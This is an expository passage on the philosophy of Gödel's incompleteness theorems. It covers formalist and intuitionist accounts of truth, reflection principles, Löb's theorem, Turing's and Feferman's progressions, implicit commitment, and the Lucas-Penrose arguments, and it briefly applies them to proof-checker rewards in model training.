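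Many readers have taken the paragraph as a blunder about Gödel's theorem. In *A Note on Wittgenstein's "Notorious Paragraph" About the Gödel Theorem*, Floyd and Putnam (2000) found a serious point in it. If Russell's system turned out to derive "not P", it would also derive "some number encodes a proof of P" while refuting this for each particular number. No structure containing only the ordinary numbers could satisfy such a system, so its word for "number" could not mean what ours means. Floyd and Putnam conclude that we should then give up translating P as "P is not provable".

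In *Floyd, Putnam, Wittgenstein*, a 2003 post on the same mailing list, Bays objects that such a discovery would give us no reason to abandon the ordinary numbers as the subject of arithmetic, and that we could instead conclude that Russell's system had derived a falsehood. In *Wittgenstein's "notorious paragraph" about the Gödel Theorem*, Lampert reads the paragraph as a failed attempt to reject Gödel's proof. He complains that Floyd and Putnam present a familiar fact, that P's truth depends on the system's consistency, as a great insight. Floyd and Putnam answered Bays and another critic, Mark Steiner, in 2006.

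Floyd and Putnam are right about the logic, whatever Wittgenstein meant. If a system refutes its own Gödel sentence, then either some of its symbols lack their usual arithmetical meanings or some of its theorems are false. Bays keeps the usual meanings and accepts that some theorems are false. Logicians ordinarily do the same with ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC derives a contradiction", and call that axiom false. Someone who defines truth as derivability in the system has to give up the usual meanings instead.

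### Actual proofs, and proofs by any correct means

In *Truth Through Proof* (2010), Alan Weir argues that, to a first approximation, a mathematical sentence is true if someone has produced an actual, physical derivation of it, and false if someone has produced one of its negation. The sentence itself does not mention proofs. Weir compares it to "it's hot now", which a confused person can say truly without knowing the time or place. The time and place help make the sentence true but are not part of what the speaker says. Similarly, a derivation on paper can make "there are infinitely many primes" true even if numbers do not exist.

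Burgess (2011), in *Alan Weir. Truth through Proof*, objects that Weir wants to say both that the number 1,000,000 exists and that no numbers exist at all. Weir had acknowledged this difficulty in the mailing-list post *Foundational Issues*, where he admits that such a position "smacks of inconsistency or hypocrisy" at first sight and offers his book as an answer.

Short statements can also lack any actual proof or refutation. The philosopher Neil Tennant gives the example that a tower of six 2s, plus 1, is prime. The tower equals 2 raised to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, so nobody could write it out in decimal digits. Unless someone finds a divisor small enough to handle, the claim will probably never have a written proof or refutation, although PA settles it in principle. Weir does not accept that all such claims lack a truth value. He allows idealised proofs, provided that we have actual proofs of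 general results about them, and he sees no good reason to limit the idealisation to proofs of finite length. This brings his view closer to Carnap's, since infinitely long proofs can serve the same purpose as the ω-rule.

Intuitionists also identify truth with provability, but not with provability in any particular formal system. L. E. J. Brouwer founded the school early in the twentieth century, and Michael Dummett and Dag Prawitz later based it on a theory of meaning. Dummett argued that to understand a mathematical statement is to be able to recognise a proof of it, so a statement that cannot possibly be proved cannot be true. Prawitz held that a statement is true if a proof of it exists, even if nobody has found the proof. Because any correct proof counts, a convincing proof that F is consistent also yields a proof of G, though not one that can be formalized in F.

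Intuitionists require a proof of "A or B" to contain a proof of A or a proof of B. Lean does not, although it may seem suited to this view because a Lean statement is the type of its own proofs. Lean's axiom of choice yields a proof of "p or not p" for every p, including statements that Lean's theory can neither prove nor disprove.

### "p or not p"

This raises a difficulty for anyone who equates truth with derivability in one system. PA derives neither its Gödel sentence G nor "not G", so on this view neither is true. But PA does derive "G or not G", so that sentence would be true although neither half of it was.

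Tarski required a definition of truth to imply, for every sentence p, that "p" is true if and only if p. A formalist who calls G neither true nor false has to give up this rule, because it would lead to a contradiction. The rule would give not G, because "G" is not true, and also not not G, because "not G" is not true either.

Perhaps the best formalist reply compares mathematics to fiction. Hartry Field, the founder of fictionalism, suggested that "Oliver Twist lived in London" is true only in the sense that it follows from Dickens's novel. The novel does not settle Oliver's blood group, but in the story he has one. So "he had group A or he did not" is true in the novel, though neither half is true in it. Nobody expects "true in the novel" to obey Tarski's rule, and a formalist can say the same of "true in PA". The reply is coherent, but a formalist who makes it can no longer claim to explain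 what "true" means when a mathematician uses it without "in PA".

Weir changes the logic instead. In his system "p or not p" is not a general law, and he argues that the remaining logic is strong enough to recover standard mathematics. An intuitionist does not face the contradiction, because showing that p could have no proof by any correct means is itself a proof of "not p". An intuitionist therefore never has grounds for calling a statement neither true nor false. The difficulty arises only for a fixed system, where mathematicians can prove that neither p nor "not p" is derivable.

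### Claims about what a system derives

A formalist who calls G neither true nor false has to claim that PA proves neither G nor its negation. That claim is itself mathematical, and so is the claim that PA is consistent, which is equivalent to a Π1 sentence about numbers. The formalist needs PA to be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence and so, on this view, would make every sentence true.

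If truth is derivability in a consistent system F, however, no claim of the form "F does not derive A" is true. For every sentence A, F derives "if 0 = 1, then A" and hence, by the first two derivability conditions, "if F derives 0 = 1, then F derives A". F also derives the contrapositive, "if F does not derive A, then F is consistent". So if F could derive that it does not derive some sentence A, it could derive its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. On the fixed-system view, then, it is never true that a sentence is independent of F, and the formalist's verdict on G is not true.

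Curry has a good answer to this. He held that claims about what formal systems derive are meaningful and are true or false in the ordinary way, and he combined them using the usual logical words. On his view, "PA does not derive G" is true because PA does not derive G, whether or not any system proves that claim.

A formalist who accepts that every claim of the form "system S does not derive sentence A" is true or false has in effect conceded the same about every Π1 sentence, whether or not any chosen system settles it. R₀, the weak system of the previous section, derives every true Σ1 sentence and, because its axioms are true, no false ones. Goldbach's conjecture is therefore true exactly when R₀ does not derive "some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes". Likewise, every Π1 sentence is true exactly when R₀ does not derive its negation.

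Curry could insist that these truths concern strings of symbols, not numbers, but strings are no less abstract than numbers, and there are infinitely many of them. In 1947, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine tried to avoid a commitment to infinitely many abstract objects by treating formulas and proofs as physical marks, of which there are only finitely many. But their arguments about how complex formulas are built from simpler ones rely on "and so on" where the usual justification is induction over all formulas, which they could not use.

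The formalist can still take the middle position that claims about derivability, and hence Π1 sentences, are true or false, while the twin prime conjecture may be neither if the axioms do not settle it. This is close to Hilbert's division between real and ideal statements. The middle position does not remove the gap premise, because "PA is consistent" is a Π1 sentence that PA does not derive.

### A consistent system that derives a falsehood

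Some consistent systems also derive false statements. As in the ZFC example, the system T, which is PA plus the axiom "PA derives a contradiction", is consistent if PA is. T derives that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but no number does. If truth were whatever a consistent system derives, "PA is inconsistent" would be true in T even though PA is consistent.

A formalist who judges systems by their usefulness might want to reject T on practical grounds, but could not show that T was wrong by watching a machine search for a contradiction in PA, however long it ran. The machine lists PA's proofs one after another and stops if it finds a contradiction. T implies that the machine will stop at some point. But for each particular number of steps, T also proves that the machine has not stopped by then, because a finite calculation settles that question.

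Warren answers that T does not contradict ordinary arithmetic, because people who use T mean something different by "number". T holds only in structures with extra elements, where the coded statement no longer describes the finite proofs that people write. T and PA can then both be true, each in its own language. This is the strongest reply available to a conventionalist. It avoids the charge that T makes a falsehood true, and it agrees with Floyd and Putnam's advice to change the translation. But it relies on a distinction between real, finite proofs and the extra elements that T counts as proofs, and anyone who draws that distinction already understands which numbers are the ordinary ones.

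Carnap's infinite rule, the ω-rule, also draws this distinction. For each number, T proves that the number does not encode a contradiction in PA. The ω-rule then gives "no number encodes a contradiction in PA", which contradicts T's extra axiom, so T with the ω-rule is inconsistent. A formalist can use this rule to explain why T is wrong, but truth then no longer coincides with anything that a proof assistant checks.

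### Gödel's reply to Carnap

Gödel wrote his own criticism of Carnap in the 1950s, in *Is Mathematics Syntax of Language?*, but did not publish it. Carnap held that mathematical sentences have no factual content and follow from linguistic rules. Gödel objected that if the rules were inconsistent, every sentence would follow from them, including every claim about the physical world. Carnap would therefore have to show that the rules are consistent before calling them empty of content. By the second incompleteness theorem, that takes mathematics beyond what the rules provide, so Carnap would be relying on mathematical knowledge to argue that mathematics is only convention.

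The philosopher Warren Goldfarb replied in 1995 that this misses how far Carnap's position went. For Carnap, only a chosen language determines which sentences are factual and which hold by rule, so there are no facts outside every language to test the rules against first. Carnap had also given a consistency proof for his second language, but warned that its significance "must not be over-estimated", because the proof used a richer language in which contradictions might appear. He was not looking for a guarantee of consistency, and his principle of tolerance allowed him to use the richer language anyway.

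Goldfarb's reply removes the charge of circularity, since Carnap never promised to justify mathematics from a neutral starting point, but it leaves a problem about applications. Suppose that someone adopts a rule by which "the number of people in the room is 0" means that exactly one person is there, and keeps the ordinary rules of arithmetic. The combination will lead to false conclusions about how many people are in a room. An engineer needs to know that the rules in use will not lead from true observations to false predictions. Deriving a string of symbols in some richer system gives that assurance only if what the string says is true. Weir raises this objection against Carnap, but Weir's own formalism also has to show that applying mathematics is safe. He concedes that most philosophers of mathematics still consider formalism hopeless.

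### What this would mean for the gap premise

If the fixed-system view were right, and mathematical truth were derivability in Lean's theory, the gap premise would be false. The truth and provability readings would always agree, and the argument for the provability reading would not show any shortcoming in what checker reward can teach. But truth would then depend on the choice of proof assistant, because proof assistants do not all derive the same statements. The claim that Lean's theory is consistent would also be neither true nor false, although everyone who relies on a Lean proof assumes that the theory is consistent. The arguments about derivability give strong reasons to reject the fixed-system view, whatever one thinks about whether numbers exist.

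If truth is provability by any correct means, as the intuitionists hold, the gap premise still stands in the form the argument uses, which compares truth with derivability in the checker's own system. Someone with good grounds for thinking Lean's theory consistent can prove the coded statement of its consistency by going beyond the theory, for instance by adding an axiom. On the intuitionist view, the statement is then true. Lean's theory, if consistent, still does not derive it, so "derivable in Lean's theory" remains narrower than "true". Carnap's infinite rules give the same result because they make the statement analytic without making it derivable.

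## Adding what a system cannot prove about itself (1939 to today)

Someone who adds the consistency of Lean's theory as an axiom can then add the consistency of the enlarged system, and so on. Logicians have studied since the 1930s how much such additions make provable, and philosophers still disagree about what justifies them.

### Reflection principles

A *reflection principle* for a system F says that what F derives is so. In a talk on the subject, Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, compares four versions:

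- *Consistency*, Con(F): F does not derive 0 = 1.
- *Local reflection*: for each sentence p, "if F derives p, then p".
- *Uniform reflection*: for each formula p(x), "for every number n, if F derives p(n), then p(n)".
- *Global reflection*: "every sentence that F derives is true".

Con(F) is in effect local reflection for the sentence 0 = 1, which F refutes. Adding Con(F) to F is enough to prove "if F derives Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture holds", because F can prove Hilbert's observation about Π1 sentences. That argument does not work for the twin prime conjecture, but local reflection includes the corresponding conditional as an instance. Uniform reflection is stronger. Over PA, it amounts to saying that if F derives p(0), p(1), p(2) and so on, then p holds of every number. This is a machine-checkable form of Carnap's ω-rule, in which a single proof that F derives all the instances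 replaces the infinitely many premises. Global reflection needs a truth predicate, which by Tarski's theorem F's own language cannot define.

Anyone who uses F seems to believe these principles already. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) calls it perverse to accept some axioms but refuse to admit that one will accept whatever they prove.

### Löb's theorem

F itself can derive almost none of this. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that F derives "if F derives p, then p" only when it also derives p, so the conditional never gives F a new theorem.

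Löb's theorem says that if F derives "if F derives p, then p", then F derives p. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger remark in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) that this is a reformulation of Gödel's second theorem, which gives a short proof. Suppose F derives the conditional but does not derive p. Then F plus "not p" is consistent, and it derives "F does not derive p" from the conditional and "not p". F can also prove that if F plus "not p" were inconsistent, F would derive p. So F plus "not p" derives its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. F must therefore derive p.

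By Löb's theorem, Lean's theory cannot prove "if 17 + 18 = 36 is provable here, then 17 + 18 = 36" unless the theory is inconsistent. It can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable here, then the conjecture holds" only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

Halbach gives a weaker result that needs only the first derivability condition: no consistent F derives every instance of local reflection. Let G be the sentence equivalent to "F does not derive G", and suppose F derived "if F derives G, then G". Then F would derive "F does not derive G", and therefore G. By the first condition, F would also derive "F derives G", so F would be inconsistent. The argument also applies to Rosser's provability predicate. A consistent system can prove its own consistency in Rosser's sense, but it cannot prove every instance of local reflection in that sense.

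### Turing's progression

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing tried to overcome incompleteness by repeatedly adding consistency statements as axioms. Stage 0 is PA, and each later finite stage is the previous one plus the statement that the previous one is consistent. Ordinals continue the counting sequence beyond the finite numbers, and ω is the first infinite ordinal. Stage ω collects the axioms of all the finite stages, stage ω + 1 adds the statement that stage ω is consistent, and so on.

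Stating the consistency of stage ω in arithmetic requires a finite description of its infinitely many axioms. A program that takes a number n and returns a description of stage n is enough, but many different programs do this. Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence, some description of stage ω + 1 yields a system that derives the sentence, and that a program can compute this description from the sentence.

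This sounds like an escape from Gödel's first theorem, at least for Π1 sentences. The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* sets it out, shows why it is not. Take Goldbach's conjecture, and write a program that, given n, checks every even number from 4 up to n. If each is a sum of two primes, the program returns the ordinary description of stage n. Let U be the system that collects the axioms of everything the program describes, and let U⁺ be U plus Con(U). If the program finds a counterexample, it returns the description of U⁺. (The program has to refer to its own text here, which it can do by a device similar to the diagonal lemma.)

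If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never finds a counterexample, so U is stage ω and U⁺ is stage ω + 1. If the conjecture is false, the program returns U⁺ from some n onwards, so U contains U⁺, including the axiom Con(U). U then derives its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA derives "if U is consistent, then Goldbach's conjecture holds". U⁺ has Con(U) as an axiom, so it derives the conjecture.

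If Goldbach's conjecture were false, U⁺ would be inconsistent and would therefore still prove the conjecture. Knowing that U⁺ really is stage ω + 1 requires already knowing that the program never finds a counterexample, which is the conjecture itself. The proof does not use the infinitely many consistency statements below stage ω.

A variant of the trick works at stage 0. Suppose a system is described as "the axioms of PA, and also n ≠ n for every even number n above 2 that is not the sum of two primes". A machine can recognise these axioms by testing n. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the list contains exactly the axioms of PA. But the consistency statement for this description implies the conjecture, since any counterexample would make the system inconsistent. Two descriptions of the same axioms can therefore have consistency statements of very different strength, and trust in PA supports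 only the statement based on the straightforward description.

Turing also hoped to reach the Π2 sentences, the class that includes the twin prime conjecture, by adding a form of local reflection at each stage. The Encyclopedia gives a proof that this fails. The axioms added to a stage T have the form "if T derives p, then p". If T derives p, the axiom follows from p. If not, "T does not derive p" is a true Π1 sentence, and the axiom follows from that. So all the stages together derive nothing beyond what follows from the starting axioms and the true Π1 sentences, and some true Π2 sentences do not follow from these. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, calls Turing's results equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to him.

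### Feferman's theorem

Solomon Feferman replaced local reflection with uniform reflection. His 1962 paper, *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, proved that every true arithmetical sentence, however many times it alternates between "for every" and "there is", can be derived at some stage of the resulting progression. The difficult proof, according to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), simulates uses of a mechanical version of the ω-rule by repeating uniform reflection along a carefully chosen description of an ordinal.

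Pakhomov and colleagues found an easier proof, which also makes the catch easier to see. Given any arithmetical sentence p, a machine can construct an ordering that has no infinite descending sequence if and only if p is true. Repeating uniform reflection along that ordering, with one step added at the end, yields a system that proves induction along the ordering, and p follows from this. If p is false, the system still proves it, but the ordering has an infinite descending sequence and so corresponds to no ordinal. Recognising that the ordering is legitimate to reflect along therefore amounts to recognising that p is true.

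They also determined how long the progression must be. If the twin prime conjecture is true, it is provable at stage ω + 1 under some description of that stage. Some other true Π2 sentences are not provable at any stage up to ω, however the stage is described.

Feferman showed that a single path through the descriptions can yield every arithmetical truth, so nobody would have to find a new path for each sentence. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, which no arithmetical formula defines. Feferman stressed that this difficulty limits what the theorems show about knowledge.

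### Does accepting the axioms justify the addition?

The tricks depend on contrived descriptions, but adding Con(PA) to PA does not require one. The usual argument for adding it relies on the notion of truth. PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so by induction on the length of proofs, everything PA proves is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove it.

Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland turned this argument against *deflationism*, the view that "true" is only a device for generalising, as in "everything she said is true", and adds no content of its own. In the late 1990s they argued that, if deflationism is right, adding a theory of truth to PA should not yield any new theorems about numbers. Cieśliński's *Truth, Conservativeness, and Provability* explains that whether it does depends on how far induction extends. Suppose we add to PA a predicate "true" with Tarski's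 clauses (for instance, "p and q" is true exactly when p is true and q is true), but allow induction only for formulas without the new word. This theory proves no new arithmetical sentences, and it cannot prove that everything PA derives is true, since that needs induction on a claim about truth. If such induction is allowed, the theory proves that PA is consistent.

Hartry Field replied that the extra strength comes from the induction, which is a principle about the whole numbers and not about truth. This is a fair account of where the strength enters, but Cieśliński found a further difficulty for the deflationist. If the weaker theory is extended only with the claim that every theorem of pure logic is true, the resulting theory already proves that every theorem of PA is true. A deflationist who keeps the theory weak therefore cannot prove even that every theorem of pure logic is true, which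 is the sort of generalisation "true" was supposed to be for.

Neil Tennant tried to justify adding the local reflection principle to a system F without appealing to truth. He argued that a person who will assert any sentence with a proof in F should also be willing to assert any sentence that they can prove to have a proof in F, and that the principle expresses this willingness. Torkel Franzén (2005), in *Deflationism and the Godel phenomena*, a post to a logic mailing list, called this justification "grossly insufficient", because being willing to assert 0 = 1 on seeing a proof that F derives it is no argument that F is consistent. Tennant (2005) answered the same day that the argument starts from the falsity of 0 = 1 and concludes, by reflection, that F does not derive it. Ketland objected that Tennant then needs a further premise, that the reasoner will not come to accept 0 = 1.

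Franzén seems to be right, because Tennant's derivation starts from the reflection principle, which was the point in question. Gottlob Frege was sincerely willing to assert whatever his system of logic derived, even though the system was inconsistent, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1901.

In 2014 Walter Dean gave the name *implicit commitment thesis* to the general idea that anyone who accepts a system's axioms is thereby committed to further statements independent of them. Dean argued against the thesis by citing positions that seem to justify one system and nothing stronger. William Tait held that finitary reasoning can prove exactly what a system called primitive recursive arithmetic proves. Daniel Isaacson held that PA contains just what our grasp of the whole numbers makes evident. If either is right, a person can coherently accept the corresponding system without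 accepting its consistency statement.

Brauer answers that Tait's finitist can accept each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic but never accepts the system as a whole, because he lacks the general notion of a function needed to survey all the axioms. Brauer concedes more to Isaacson, granting that a creature could understand numbers well enough to accept PA without having the concept of a proof, and that it would then have no commitment to reflection. Humans have that concept, so Brauer restricts the thesis to reasoners like us.

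Brauer's positive argument is that if a system's axioms are beyond mathematical doubt, then local reflection is too, because there is no plausible scenario in which the axioms hold but something they prove fails. He gives Robinson arithmetic as an example, and he admits that the argument does not extend to systems we believe with less than certainty. Extending it would imply that nobody could justifiably believe an inconsistent system, and Frege presumably did. The argument therefore covers Lean's theory only if its strong axioms are certain, which few people would claim.

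Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment*, derive uniform reflection from two weaker constraints on what a person's commitments include. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that commitments can satisfy either constraint alone without adding anything to the original system. Uniform reflection follows only from the two together, so a sceptic has to say which one to reject.

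Halbach is the most sceptical. In his slides he offers the suspicion that "Implicit commitment is a delusion". He thinks people tacitly assume a structure that the axioms describe, or a theory of truth, put together an informal soundness proof, and forget what they assumed. He also gives a worrying example, a theory that adds to PA a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing the word "true". This theory proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as PA, and it also proves that whatever follows by logic alone is true. One can then add the statement that everything this theory derives is true, then the same statement about the enlarged theory, and so on. Every finite stage proves only true arithmetical sentences, but stage ω + 1 is inconsistent. Defenders of implicit commitment can reply that the starting theory was unreasonable, but they must then explain what makes a theory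 reasonable. Halbach says that more examples and a sharper thesis are needed to settle the matter.

PA is in a better position than these cases because we have a clear idea of the structure its axioms describe. That idea directly supports adding Con(PA), whether or not it was implicit in accepting PA.

### When trainers add axioms

Suppose trainers take Lean's theory, call it L, and add the coded statement of its consistency as an axiom. A model can now prove that statement in one line and earn a reward that the old checker would never have given. The trainers could then add the consistency of the enlarged system, or a stronger reflection principle. (Lean's universes, types whose objects are themselves types, already strengthen it in a comparable way.)

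Reflection separates the two readings of a model's state more sharply than a single unprovable sentence does. Suppose a model accepts "if L derives p, then p" for every p. On the truth reading, the model is right about all these conditionals as long as L is sound. On the provability reading, its state represents that L derives each conditional, which by Löb's theorem is true only when L derives p. The model would therefore be wrong about the conditional for every underivable p, such as "if L derives 17 + 18 = 36, then 17 + 18 = 36". Asserting p after learning that L derives it would not separate the readings, since both count p as right. The checker for L never rewards the conditional for an underivable p, so a model would have to learn the general principle from another source, such as its training on ordinary text or an axiom that the trainers add.

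Adding axioms also weakens the argument for the provability reading. The content premise supports that reading only while "L derives p" explains the rewards. Once the trainers add an axiom, the model earns rewards for statements that L does not derive, so "L derives p" no longer explains them. A defender who says the content has shifted to derivability in the new system must accept that the model's state about 17 + 18 = 35 changed its content because of an axiom that no proof of the sum uses. The defender might do better with "derivable in whatever system the trainers currently use", which ties the content to no particular system. But if the trainers add only axioms they have good reason to think true, the truth of those axioms helps explain why the model's theorems can be relied on from one system to the next.

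The provability reading has a strong answer if the trainers use a fixed program to generate the additions. A machine can run the program and list every proof in every system it produces, so the systems together make up one formal system, M. If M is consistent, it does not derive Con(M), and "M derives p" explains every reward the model earns. The same is true at stage ω + 1 and beyond, because a program that describes a stage also describes one system. As Pakhomov and colleagues note, no single computable description yields every true Π1 sentence. A trainer could pick a description that makes Goldbach's conjecture provable, but only by knowing that the conjecture is true or by guessing, and the checker would accept the resulting one-line proof in both cases.

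The better the case for implicit commitment, the view that accepting a system already commits one to reflection, the more routine adding reflection becomes and the easier it is to automate. If a program makes the additions, all the rewarded proofs belong to one formal system. They go beyond it only if the trainers choose axioms by a judgement that no program reproduces. Even then, any actual training run involves finitely many additions, so one can always name a system afterwards that covers them all, though the rewards given up to some point do not determine which system it will be. Whether human judgement about axioms follows a fixed procedure is also the question at issue in arguments from Gödel's theorems that the mind is not a machine.

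## Whether human mathematicians escape the limit (1951 to today)

In his 1951 Gibbs Lecture to the American Mathematical Society, Gödel claimed that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". It is weaker than the popular view that his theorems show the human mind is not a machine.

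### Gödel's disjunction

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reconstructs the argument in terms of derivability in a formal system F, human provability, and truth. A sentence is *humanly provable* if people could prove it given unlimited time and memory and if they made no mistakes. The argument assumes that every humanly provable sentence is true. A machine can list the theorems of any formal system, and any machine that lists sentences corresponds to some formal system. So asking whether the mind is a machine, at least in mathematics, amounts to asking whether some F derives exactly the humanly provable sentences.

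If F is sound, then Con(F) is true but F does not derive it. This alone does not show that people can prove more than F does. But if people can prove that F is sound, they can also prove Con(F), which F does not derive. Gödel's conclusion was likewise conditional. He said that anyone who claims to see with mathematical certainty that the axioms and rules of F are correct cannot consistently also believe that F contains all of mathematics.

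Suppose that some F derives exactly the humanly provable sentences. F is then sound, because those sentences are all true. Con(F) is therefore true, so people cannot refute it, and F does not derive it, so people cannot prove it either. This makes Con(F) a problem about whole numbers that people can never settle. Hence at least one of two claims holds, and possibly both. The *no-machine claim* is that no formal system derives exactly the humanly provable sentences. The *unsolvability claim* is that some arithmetical truths are not humanly provable.

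People keep going beyond particular systems. Second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, derives Con(PA). Third-order arithmetic derives the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and the pattern continues into set theory. Gödel saw that this does not rule out a single system that derives everything people could ever prove. If one exists, he said, people cannot fully understand how their own minds work, and they mistake this inability for a sign that their minds are inexhaustible.

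Gödel thought that either claim would count against materialism. If the no-machine claim holds, the mind seems to be more than the brain, which looks like a finite machine. If the unsolvability claim holds, he argued, mathematics cannot be purely our own creation, because a creator knows everything about what he creates. The second inference is doubtful. A programmer who writes every line of a program may still have no way to find out whether it will ever stop. Gödel could reply that in that case the programmer did not choose whether it stops. Gödel believed the no-machine claim and rejected the unsolvability claim, though he admitted that he could prove neither opinion. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) reports that he shared Hilbert's confidence that we can solve every mathematical problem.

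### Lucas and the question of consistency

The British philosopher John Lucas thought that Gödel had been too cautious. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), he argued that a machine is a concrete instance of a formal system, so for every consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true but that we can see to be true. He concluded that minds are different from machines.

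The standard reply is that we can see that the formula G is true only if we know that the machine's formal system F is consistent. Otherwise, we know only the conditional "if F is consistent, then G", which F also proves.

Koellner shows how hard it can be to know whether a system is consistent. His example is PA plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, but PA plus Goldbach's conjecture works the same way. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this system has only true axioms, so it is consistent. If the conjecture is false, PA refutes it, so the system is inconsistent. To know whether the system is consistent, Lucas would therefore have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

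Lucas could answer that his claim is about what people can do in principle. But a mind that could recognise every consistent system would know every true Π1 sentence, and no machine can list exactly those sentences. Assuming that people have this ability therefore presupposes that they are not machines, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

Suppose Lucas instead follows a fixed mechanical method that, for every consistent machine, names a sentence the machine does not list. Cheng reports a theorem that the sentences named by any such method are jointly inconsistent. To prove this, suppose the sentences were consistent. Since the method is mechanical, a machine could list all of them, and the method would then name a sentence missing from that list, which is a contradiction. Lucas would deny that his method is mechanical, but his case then depends entirely on an ability to recognise consistent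 systems, which he has not shown that anyone has.

Knowing that a system is consistent may not be enough to justify extending it. PA plus the axiom "PA derives a contradiction" is consistent but derives its own inconsistency, so adding the true statement that it is consistent produces a contradiction. Cheng points out that a person who wants to add consistency statements indefinitely needs a stronger assumption than consistency, namely that the system derives no false Σ1 sentence.

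In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf identified another hidden assumption, that if I am a machine, I can know which one. According to Shapiro's mailing-list post *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006), the argument does establish that if an idealised version of me is a particular machine, I cannot prove with mathematical certainty that I am that machine. Shapiro adds that I could still have very good inductive evidence for it. For example, scientists might build a program from a detailed scan of a mathematician's brain and find over many years that it always gives her answers. She would then have good reason to believe that the program lists what she can prove, and so that it is consistent, but not a proof.

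Lucas replied in 1968 that his argument could refute any particular version of mechanism, the view that minds are machines, once the mechanist had named a machine. The argument works against a mechanist who names a machine that people can prove consistent, but it gives no reason to reject the claim that we are some unspecified machine.

### Knowing that you are a machine, and knowing which

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt made the distinction precise. Koellner presents his results in a system that adds two notions to PA. One is truth, governed by Tarski's clauses. The other is human provability, which has four axioms:

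- People can prove every truth of pure logic.
- If people can prove A and can prove "if A then B", they can prove B.
- If people can prove A, then A is true.
- If people can prove A, they can prove that they can prove it.

The system also assumes that people can prove all these axioms and the axioms of PA. These assumptions are generous, since most truths of pure logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner accepts them because they favour Lucas. If the axioms don't rule out that even this powerful mind is a machine, weaker assumptions won't rule it out either.

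Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in this framework, which supports Gödel's description of it as an established fact. He also distinguished three versions of mechanism, here limited to arithmetical sentences:

- Some machine lists exactly what people can prove. Reinhardt showed that the axioms are consistent with this.
- People can prove that some machine lists exactly what they can prove. Reinhardt conjectured that the axioms are consistent with this too, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000.
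- There is a particular machine of which people can prove that it lists exactly what they can prove. Reinhardt showed that the axioms refute this.

The refutation follows Gödel's reasoning. Suppose people can prove that a certain machine lists exactly what they can prove. They can also prove that 0 = 1 is not humanly provable, because they can prove that 0 ≠ 1 and that whatever is humanly provable is true. So they can prove that the machine never lists 0 = 1, which means it is consistent. The machine would then list its own consistency statement, contrary to the second incompleteness theorem.

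The other two versions escape because knowing that something exists is different from knowing which thing it is. A person can know that one ticket in a lottery will win without knowing which one. Cheng notes that even if some machine does match the mind, no mechanical procedure could go through all possible programs and pick out the matching ones.

Reinhardt's and Carlson's theorems show that nobody can refute mechanism from these axioms alone, and Koellner finds it hard to see what further assumption Lucas was relying on. But mechanism's consistency with the axioms does not show that the mind is a machine, or even that it really could be one. PA, for example, is consistent with the false statement that PA derives a contradiction.

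### Penrose's later argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The new argument does not require me to know which machine I am. Suppose a formal system F derives exactly what I can prove. Let F′ be F plus the statement "F derives exactly what I can prove". Everything I can prove is true, so F is sound. The added statement is true by supposition, so F′ is sound too. Its Gödel sentence, G′, is therefore true, and F′ does not derive it. I have now proved that if F derives exactly what I can prove, then G′ is true, so F derives this conditional. F′ has the condition as an axiom, so F′ derives G′, which is a contradiction. Therefore F does not derive exactly what I can prove, and the same goes for every other system.

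In this argument, F has to derive sentences about what I can prove as well as sentences about numbers. The claim that everything I can prove is true must also cover these sentences, including ones that themselves contain "true" and "provable". The argument cannot be stated in Reinhardt's framework, because there the word "true" never applies to sentences that contain it. Lifting this restriction brings back the liar paradox, the contradiction behind Tarski's theorem. Stewart Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003), concludes that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if truth and provability are unrestricted, and that the usual restrictions either invalidate his reasoning or need assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

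Gödel had expected that solving these paradoxes would lead to "a clear proof that mind is not machine". Koellner (2018) tested this idea in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, using DTK, a system that extends a theory of truth by Feferman. In DTK, "true" can apply to sentences that contain "true", but some sentences, such as the liar sentence, are *indeterminate*, meaning that they are neither true nor false. All arithmetical sentences are determinate. The rule "A is true if and only if A" applies only to determinate sentences, as does the inference from a proof of A in DTK to the conclusion that A is humanly provable.

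DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument fails in it. According to Koellner, the argument applies the rules for "true" and "provable" to indeterminate sentences. Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan answered in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022) that both steps are legitimate if the formulas are read as being about arithmetical sentences, although they grant that the argument remains partly inconclusive. Koellner also showed that, for arithmetical sentences, DTK can neither prove nor refute either the no-machine claim or the unsolvability claim. This still holds when he strengthens the principles about human provability, and he gives reasons to think that no plausible change in the theory of truth would help settle the claims.

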